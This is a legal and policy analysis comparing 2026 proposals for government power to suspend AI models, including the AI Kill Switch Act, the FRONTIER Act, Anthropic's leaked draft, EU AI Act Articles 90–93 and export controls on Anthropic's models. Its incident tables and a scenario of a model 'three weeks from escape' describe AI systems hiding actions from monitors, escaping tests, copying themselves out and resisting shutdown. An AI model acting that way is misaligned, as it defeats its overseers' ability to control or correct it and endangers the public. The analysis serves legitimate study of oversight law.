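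Since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), American courts have also interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies. A developer could therefore contest what "concealment" means as well as whether it happened. The government might cite *Martin v. Mott* and argue that the word "determines" makes the Secretary the sole judge of the facts. But the draft expressly lets companies seek judicial review of an order, and if the government were right, the court would have little left to review except the choice of measure.

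### The first week of an order

A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to reply. If the Secretary does not reply, the petition fails. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that files at the last moment could be under it for a week before the petition is resolved.

The draft doesn't require the company to petition the Secretary before going to court, and it doesn't stop judges from suspending an order while they consider the case. In deciding whether to suspend an order, federal judges usually consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, and how a suspension would affect other people and the public interest. A developer losing customers by the hour might show such harm, but a warning about public safety from the Secretary would weigh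 heavily against a suspension.

Petitioning the Secretary may even delay the court case. When a party asks an agency to reconsider an order, the appeals court in Washington generally treats the order as not yet final for that party and will not hear its challenge until the agency responds. Unless the judges decided that the bill overrode this rule, a company could lose up to five days by petitioning instead of going straight to court.

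The Secretary's determination is not legally conclusive, because the company can use its logs to overturn it in court. But the determination would stand until a judge intervened, which could take several days, and if the order was short, a judge might never intervene. For example, the Secretary might suspend a model on Monday and lift the order on Friday, after some customers have moved to a rival. The draft offers no compensation, and a court might dismiss a later challenge as moot, although American law makes an exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur.

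This is still better for the company than a conclusive declaration. Congress could shorten the period without review, for example by requiring a court hearing within 72 hours, and still keep the order in force during the first days.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would take in more each day than the maximum penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more to such a company.

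The draft's clause on minor violations creates a bigger problem. It excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but if a company's shutdown mechanism failed after a shutdown order, the company could have a month to repair it without penalty while the model kept running.

### Incidents that begin in a test

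An event counts as a covered incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The draft defines it as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods, but doesn't define "other structured testing".

HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* defends the testing exclusion by saying that nobody wants to punish companies for stress-testing their own models. Testers try to provoke concealment and sabotage, so without the exclusion, every successful test could expose the company to an order.

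The exclusion is hard to apply when a test causes harm elsewhere, as it did at Hugging Face. If the exclusion depends on where an event began, it covers everything the model does during the test, wherever the damage occurs. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* takes this view and concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power. If the exclusion depends instead on where the conduct takes place, it stops applying once the model leaves the controlled environment. Anadolu Agency is more cautious than Tom's Hardware, saying that the breach would not necessarily have activated the law.

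| Event | Exclusion depends on where the event began | Exclusion depends on where the conduct takes place |
|---|---|---|
| A model hides its actions from a monitor inside a sealed test | Exempt | Exempt |
| A model escapes from a test, evades its monitors and enters another company's servers | Exempt | Covered |
| A model escapes from a test and disables hospital equipment, causing 10 deaths | Exempt | Covered |
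| A model hides its actions from a monitor while working for a customer | Covered | Covered |

The better test is probably where the conduct took place. Red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and another company's network is not one. The alternative test would leave the Secretary powerless if a model killed people during a test, which Congress is very unlikely to intend. In their press release, the sponsors also presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, though judges give such statements little weight.

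A developer would have a serious counterargument, because the draft requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, so "other structured testing" might include a test that has reached the open internet. The sponsors' press release also refers to "deployed" models going rogue, which suggests the sponsors were not thinking of models under test.

Congress could resolve this by limiting the exclusion to events that affect nobody outside the test. Testers could still provoke bad behaviour freely, and a company would gain nothing by labelling a trial with real customers a structured test.

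It is also unclear whether training counts as testing. If an agent subverts its monitor while practising tasks during training, that could be a covered incident, whereas the same behaviour in a test would be exempt.

### The case for waiting for an incident

The main advantage of an incident trigger is that it depends on facts people can check. Two engineers with the same logs will usually agree on whether a model copied its weights to an outside server, but they are much less likely to agree on the chance that it will do so next month.

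An incident trigger is also harder to use as a pretext, because a government that wants to punish a company must first find an incident there. The AI Kill Switch Act weakens this protection somewhat by counting minor concealment and unintended goals as incidents. If every large developer has such incidents, a hostile Secretary can choose which developer to act against. The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage is much harder to abuse.

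The main weakness is that the power becomes available only after something has gone wrong. How much this matters depends on how much of the total harm the first incident causes. Suppose an escaped agent damages one company's servers and would go on to do the same damage to nineteen more companies. An order issued after the first attack could prevent 95% of the harm. But if the first incident is the release of a deadly pathogen, an order would prevent very little.

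The bill's categories that don't require harm reduce this weakness, because a system that conceals its abilities or resists shutdown may do so before it causes serious damage. But they help little when a model does what a dangerous user asks. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen might not conceal its abilities or resist shutdown. The Secretary might then have no covered incident to act on until 10 people had died, and even then the developer could dispute who intended what.

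The bill also would not have applied to one of the two episodes its sponsors cite, because a weakness that researchers discover is not a covered incident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department did so after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. Lieu argues that the department had to improvise with a trade law because it had nothing better, but the Secretary could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act either.

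Lieu often describes his bill as if it had a risk trigger. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports his remark in October that people must be able to turn off a system with "capabilities you did not expect". The bill would make companies keep the ability to turn systems off, but it would not let the Secretary order them to do so because of a surprising capability alone. The draft mentions "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident" only in a passage about the graduated controls that companies might have to build. Moving those words into the clause on emergency orders would turn the incident trigger into a risk trigger.

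### Thierer's objections and the sponsors' reply

Adam Thierer, a technology policy specialist at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raises several objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. One is that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about the first intrusion, though an order could still prevent a second. Companies would have 15 days to report, and the Secretary must learn of the intrusion, consult two colleagues and make a determination before issuing an order.

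Thierer also expects companies to do only what the government's standard requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen, but the article's evidence comes from the drone industry. Reason blames America's lack of a commercial drone industry on years of approvals and paperwork, while a more permissive China came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa, which he says is illegal in America. Both examples are arguments against requiring permission in advance, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't do. Lieu made much the same point on CNBC when he said, "We don't slow down how they build their models".

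Keeping a shutdown capability should also cost little for a model that runs on a company's own or rented servers. Anthropic evidently had the capability already, because in June it cut off all customers' access to the two models when it could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. This answers part of Thierer's complaint about cost, but it suggests that the capability requirement would change little at the leading companies. The bill's more important innovation is the government's power to order a shutdown.

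Thierer argues that this power could put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. An order would directly affect only a company that had an incident, but foreign customers might still prefer a supplier whose systems the US government can't shut down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts in the sponsors' press release that developers who can shut down their agents will instead win customers from those who can't. Neither offers evidence. Beall's argument is also a better case for a shutdown capability than for a government order, since a company can advertise its own off switch without giving anyone else authority over it.

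A critic writing in CyberScoop argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would attract attackers. The critic compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access, but concedes that the analogy has limits. Anadolu Agency points out that the bill would leave the switch with the company and give Homeland Security no direct access to the company's servers. An intruder could still target the switch, and CISA's rules would need to address that.

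Thierer's strongest objection is that the government could abuse the power. He calls a government kill switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" and raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. Reason reports that Congress abandoned a proposed internet kill switch in 2010 partly because of similar fears. The bill's broad definitions give this objection some force, since a Secretary who disliked a chatbot's political answers could look for a minor act of concealment to justify an order. The proportionality rule and judicial review should eventually defeat such an order, but perhaps too late if it were issued the week before an election.

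Lieu replies that the government already removes dangerous products from the market. The Food and Drug Administration recalls contaminated food, and other agencies recall toys and cars. He also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making AI companies maintain a shutdown capability, though supporting that requirement is different from supporting a cabinet secretary's power to order a shutdown.

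The comparison with food recalls favours a different bill. The FDA can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability that contaminated food will cause serious illness or death, even if nobody has fallen ill, so its power has a risk trigger. It must offer the company a hearing within two days of the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could reject a company's petition by not answering it for five days.

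## Triggers that require an imminent catastrophic risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that has not yet harmed anyone. The bill's text of 22 July 2026 requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk".

### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

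- gives help that isn't publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill sets no probability threshold for "foreseeable and material". It also doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of an order, although elsewhere it has auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

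The words "single incident" could exclude large losses made up of many small ones. Suppose an unsupervised agent steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over six months. The total is $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 200,000 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. Lost share value doesn't count towards the threshold, so an attack that mainly caused share prices to fall would not qualify.

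Ordinary malfunctions fall outside the definition. If an error by a model helping to run a power grid cut electricity to hospitals and killed 60 patients, the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon, committed anything like murder or escaped anyone's control. The Secretary probably could not act on that risk, even if engineers had clearly foreseen it.

The bill also has three exclusions. The first covers information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook would be exempt, but one that assembles scattered public facts into a workable plan for a pathogen might not be, because the plan may not exist anywhere else. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation. The third covers harm that a model causes together with other software if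 the model did not contribute materially, which adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The emergency power applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. It has no revenue requirement, so it would cover a start-up with no customers, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

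### The Secretary's finding and the order

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose consent is not required. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must first use them to prepare a technical assessment. This rule could have a perverse effect, because a Secretary who publishes no methods never has to prepare an assessment. In Canada, the government lost in court partly because it lacked an assessment that officials had requested.

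The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be before issuing an order. At a later hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which let agencies suspend contractors on adequate evidence, define the term as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the standard would be close to a reasonable-grounds test.

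Some of the evidence would come from outside organisations that the Commerce Department licenses to assess the largest developers. An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This duty applies only to assessments of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral or answer it.

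An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. It can be partial, for example by barring certain users or allowing training to continue only with specified safeguards. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This avoids most arguments about whether a retrained model is still the same model, but a single order could therefore stop much of a company's future work.

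The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, such as leaving a dangerous model where a foreign state could steal it, but the Secretary's orders can restrict only development, deployment and internal use. If a company had finished training such a model and was only storing it on a poorly protected server, the Secretary could recognise the danger but would have no clear power to require better security.

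### Up to 45 days without a court

The Secretary can stop a model before completing the finding by issuing a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination". The Secretary should normally first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk is too imminent, the Secretary can skip these steps, but must explain why in writing and give the developer a prompt chance afterwards to fix the problem. The table shows the slowest timetable for a developer that asks for a hearing.

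| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

The Commerce Department runs the hearing itself, but it must give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on, and it bears the burden of justifying the order. An earlier request speeds up the process, since the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then.

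No court can review a provisional order before a final order replaces it, except on a claim that the power itself violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether this exception would help a company that accepts that the power is constitutional but says the Secretary used it to punish political criticism. If no final order follows, the ordinary challenge never becomes available, so a Secretary could suspend a model for more than six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it on the facts before a judge. The Secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order against the same work without materially different facts.

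During those weeks, the Secretary's determination would be almost as protected from court review as a conclusive declaration. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could go to court immediately.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.

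The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge can cancel the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The bill applies the same test to temporarily suspending the order, so a judge apparently could not pause it just because the developer seemed likely to win and was losing customers.

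A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, half the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act, but anyone who wilfully disobeyed could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from an improvised ban, but, oddly, an official who claimed a smaller or more distant danger could still try to restrict the model under another law.

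### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its case there. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a judge of the district court in Washington could then order the suspension, and that no other department or official could suspend a model.

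The harm thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but fewer causes of harm count. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would therefore not trigger the powers.

The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (5 November 2026) calls the bill an early, private draft and notes that no reported incident at a leading AI company has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This indicates how high the threshold is, but a court might still have granted a petition, because the trigger depends on what might happen next.

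| | FRONTIER Act, 22 July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Biological (cyberattacks count separately) |
| While the facts are in dispute | The Secretary can stop the model for up to 45 days | The model keeps running until a judge orders otherwise |
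| In court | The developer must show that the order was unlawful | The government must prove the risk |

### What changes when a court decides

Under the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a federal safety agency can ask a court to act against a consumer product that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury. The court decides whether the product meets that standard.

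Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if they receive sworn evidence of immediate and irreparable injury. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A statute that gives the decision to a court should state whether this procedure is available. Otherwise, a developer might argue that the statute's own procedure replaces it.

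The more important difference is who is harmed by delay. Suppose it takes ten days to find out whether a warning is genuine. If the Secretary has already stopped the model and the warning proves false, the developer has lost ten days of business. If the government is still trying to persuade a judge and the warning proves true, a dangerous model has had ten more days to act.

Secrecy is a problem under both texts. Court files are normally open, and a petition explaining how a model helps people make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. Judges can seal such documents, but intelligence is harder to use because the government usually can't win a civil case with evidence that its opponent never sees. Congress has made exceptions, such as letting the government show classified evidence to the judges alone when a group challenges its designation as a foreign terrorist organisation. An AI statute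 could include a similar exception.

The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for its hearings. If the Secretary acted on a secret report about a foreign plot to steal a model, the developer could demand to see the report. A provisional suspension could still attract less publicity than a court case, because the Secretary would publish only final orders and Congress could receive secret details in a classified annex.

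A court-decided trigger also changes who wins when experts disagree. One competent testing team might conclude that a model could evade its developer's control, while another concludes that it couldn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could adopt the first report and explain what was wrong with the second, and that decision would probably survive judicial review. A judge deciding the matter afresh would have to choose between the reports. If the ordinary civil standard applied and the judge found them equally convincing, the government would lose.

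Even then, the government would have to prove only a risk of disaster, and the ruling would depend heavily on how the judge interpreted "imminent".

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In a Transformer article that Stanciuc summarises, Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it made models much harder to block and set no standards for the independent evaluators who would check developers' models. These weaknesses are connected, because an evaluator's report would probably be the government's main evidence in court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A judge would then have good reason to distrust an evaluator's report, whichever side it favoured.

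Bullock was nevertheless one of the draft's milder critics. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his view that a weaker shutdown power might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. He alluded to a hypothetical president who disliked a particular AI company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. CNA reports that the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

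thezvi drew a harsher conclusion from the same history, arguing that Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Perhaps that is a fair reading of the company's motives, but a company can have selfish reasons for proposing a sound safeguard. The better question is whether the judge must act before the model stops. A statute could let the Secretary suspend a model for seven days and end the order automatically unless a judge extended it. A hostile official could still do some damage in a week, but far less than in 45 days.

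Anthropic's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and called its policies sensible, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a fuller answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language. He said the blocking power was meant to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to stop a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards".

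That aim is broader than the trigger in the leaked text. A model can have dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards for months without threatening imminent harm. A court could decide whether such a model meets the condition from test results and security measures, with much less need to forecast when a disaster would happen. If Anthropic rewrote the trigger to match Cimino's description, the government could satisfy it more easily in one respect than the FRONTIER Act's trigger, though a judge would still decide.

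The revision Anthropic has announced is to a different part of the draft. Stanciuc reports that the company told lawmakers its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a competing Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

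### Two meanings of "imminent"

In everyday speech, harm is imminent when it is about to occur. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster applied a similar idea to war in 1841. He wrote that a country could strike first in self-defence only if the need was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation.

On a second reading, a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm is far away. Attorney General Eric Holder relied partly on this idea in 2012 to defend American strikes on suspected terrorists abroad, arguing that imminence depends partly on the window of opportunity to act and on the harm that missing it would cause. The Justice Department went further in a leaked paper on the policy, maintaining that the government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that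 this deprived "imminent" of its ordinary meaning.

American environmental cases give officials some support for acting early. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that an "imminent" danger requires a threat that exists now, although its effects may come later. In a 1972 pesticide case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to limit "imminent hazard" to a crisis. It considered a hazard imminent if serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take. Appeals under the FRONTIER Act would go to the same court.

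The bill's definition is looser than either reading. It requires the *risk* to be present or impending, but doesn't specify when the harm must occur. A model that might cause a disaster in ten years presents a risk today, so the definition, taken literally, makes almost every catastrophic risk imminent.

A court would probably resist that result, because the bill uses "catastrophic risk" alone in many places and adds "imminent" for emergency orders. The developer could also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition. The government would cite *Meghrig* in response. The outcome is hard to predict, and Congress could avoid the dispute by stating what must be close in time.

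### A model three weeks from escape

Suppose that on 1 March a developer is training a model that engineers expect to become uncontainable around 22 March. By then, it will probably be able to copy itself to outside servers and resist every attempt to remove it. Nobody expects it to hurt anyone immediately. It could attack water systems and kill more than 50 people in August, after the roughly five months it would need to gather money and computing power.

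| Date | Could an order still prevent the harm? | "Harm is about to occur" | "The last chance is about to pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Yes | Not met | Arguable, with three weeks left |
| 15 March | Yes | Not met | Met |
| 1 April | Probably not | Not met | Not met, because the chance has gone |
| Mid-August | Probably not | Met | Not met |

Suppose a model has been running on other people's computers since March and is about to cause harm in August. If imminence means that harm is about to occur, the government gets its emergency power only in August. By then the power is nearly useless, because stopping the developer's copy won't retrieve the other copies.

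The last-chance reading works much better here, but the deadline depends on how quickly the government can act. If the engineers' estimate could be off by a week, the model might escape any time after 15 March, so that is the last safe date. A Secretary with the evidence ready could wait almost until then. If the government needed five days to prepare a court petition and the judge needed another five to decide, the government would have to start by 5 March. A trigger that requires a court decision therefore has to become available earlier than one an official can use alone.

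The last-chance reading could also rule out an order on 1 April, after the escape, because it is too late to prevent the disaster completely, even though shutting down the remaining copies might still reduce it. A good definition would allow an order when grave harm is about to occur or when the chance to prevent it is about to pass.

Without limits, however, the second part could justify suspending almost any ambitious training run, since someone can always argue that this model is the last controllable one. The official should have to identify the event after which an order would fail, give evidence of when it is likely to happen, and explain why a milder or later measure would not work. In this case, if the developer offered to continue training with every outside network disconnected, the Secretary would need a reason to think that the model could escape anyway.

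The FRONTIER Act would probably let the Secretary act in March, because evading control is one of its three routes to harm and the risk is already present. The developer's only remaining argument would be a technical one. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model that had used only nine-tenths of that amount might not yet qualify. This argument would be strong enough to take up time, but a court would probably reject it, since the bill expressly allows orders against development and treats a company that has begun training a frontier model as a frontier developer.

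Stopping the training also leaves the underlying danger in place. A provisional order served on 1 March could last until 15 April, and a final order issued on 15 April could last until 14 July. If the developer had changed nothing by then, restarting the run would again leave the model three weeks from escape, so the Secretary could make the same finding every 90 days. Renewing the order is sensible while the danger remains, but it would turn an emergency power into an indefinite ban on one company's model, while competitors might be approaching the same point with models that no order covered.

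Anthropic's draft would be less reliable in this case. If the judge read "imminent" as describing the deaths in August, the petition would fail in March. The developer could also object that the draft lets a court block only a model's release or use, and a training run is neither. The government's best reply would be that training an agent involves using it, just as training arguably counts as operating the agent under Lord Clement-Jones's amendment.

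### The SAFE AI Act outline and California's recommendations

Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act that uses the phrase "serious and immediate danger". The phrase sets no threshold for deaths or damage, so "serious" could mean anything from a local power cut to a pandemic. "Immediate" also suggests a shorter time than "imminent". In the March example, the developer would argue that an attack in August is not an immediate danger, while the government would reply that the danger is the escape. A bill based on the outline would need to specify whether the attack or the escape must be immediate.

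California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 have no legal force. Before any state official could use an emergency power based on them, the legislature would have to define the trigger, choose who decides and set the standard of belief.

The FRONTIER Act would not clearly prevent a state from ordering a model shut down. It stops states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but its rule against suspending a model by other means binds only federal officials. A developer would still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal scheme, particularly if the Secretary had examined the same model and decided to leave it running.

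In the reply that thezvi reprints, Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted to clarify that states would keep an important role in regulating a developer's *capacity* to shut down a model. He did not mention letting states order a shutdown.

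## Restricting AI models under laws already in force

Governments can restrict an AI model without declaring an AI emergency. Besides general emergency statutes such as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act and the US National Emergencies Act, they can use laws on product markets, exports and government purchasing. The conditions in these laws are mostly easier to meet than the triggers in the 2026 proposals. The US government used two kinds of these laws against Anthropic in 2026.

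### Articles 90 to 93 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act.

1. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the facts and its reasons.
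2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying with the Act.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can do so when the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert.
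4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These requests are close to orders. If a developer intentionally or negligently ignores one, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking for an extra safeguard, but not before asking the developer to take the model off the market. This gap seems unintended, and EU courts would probably narrow it through proportionality, which requires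 the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Still, a developer could not defeat a recall simply by showing that no evaluation had taken place.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that stems from a model's advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to be imminent. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

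The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of restricting the model. It could probably challenge a request before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, but the request would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

These powers concern the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training, but Article 93 does not let them stop the training. The Commission does not appear to have publicly announced any use of Article 93 by early December 2026. It may have used the earlier steps without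 announcing it, because it doesn't have to publish its requests for information.

### The export order against Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter meant Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

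The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad.

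Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground required him to find that anything had gone wrong, that harm was imminent, or that anyone might die.

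A Reuters report on the letter, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), confirms that Lutnick named the risk from foreign military intelligence. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, complained that he had given no specific details. Officials had told the company only orally about a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

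Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the bureau did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He said the technical assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

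### Doubts about the legal basis

Export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology. Most of Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. They use it over the internet, while it runs on Anthropic's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the export bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for fears about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but saw no precedent for a rule that covered every foreign person regardless of country.

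Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A challenger has few other arguments, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company therefore can't ask a court to cancel the finding of "unacceptable risk" merely because it was arbitrary. It must show that the department acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution. This makes the finding nearly conclusive on the facts, even though the statute doesn't use the word "conclusive".

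The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He cited "appropriate safeguards", but Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to adjust the controls again. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and customers regained access the next day. This gave the government a strong argument that Legion's case no longer had a practical purpose.

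### Why Lieu called it awkward

Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, complained that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against the models. In an August article, he wrote that export law defines no risk thresholds and provides no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

He is right about the thresholds. On 18 June he and three other members of the House had asked Lutnick what standard the department applied, which outside evaluators it had used, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. The letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before controlling an emerging technology. Jay Obernolte, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, also signed the letter,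 and within five weeks he and Lieu each had a bill.

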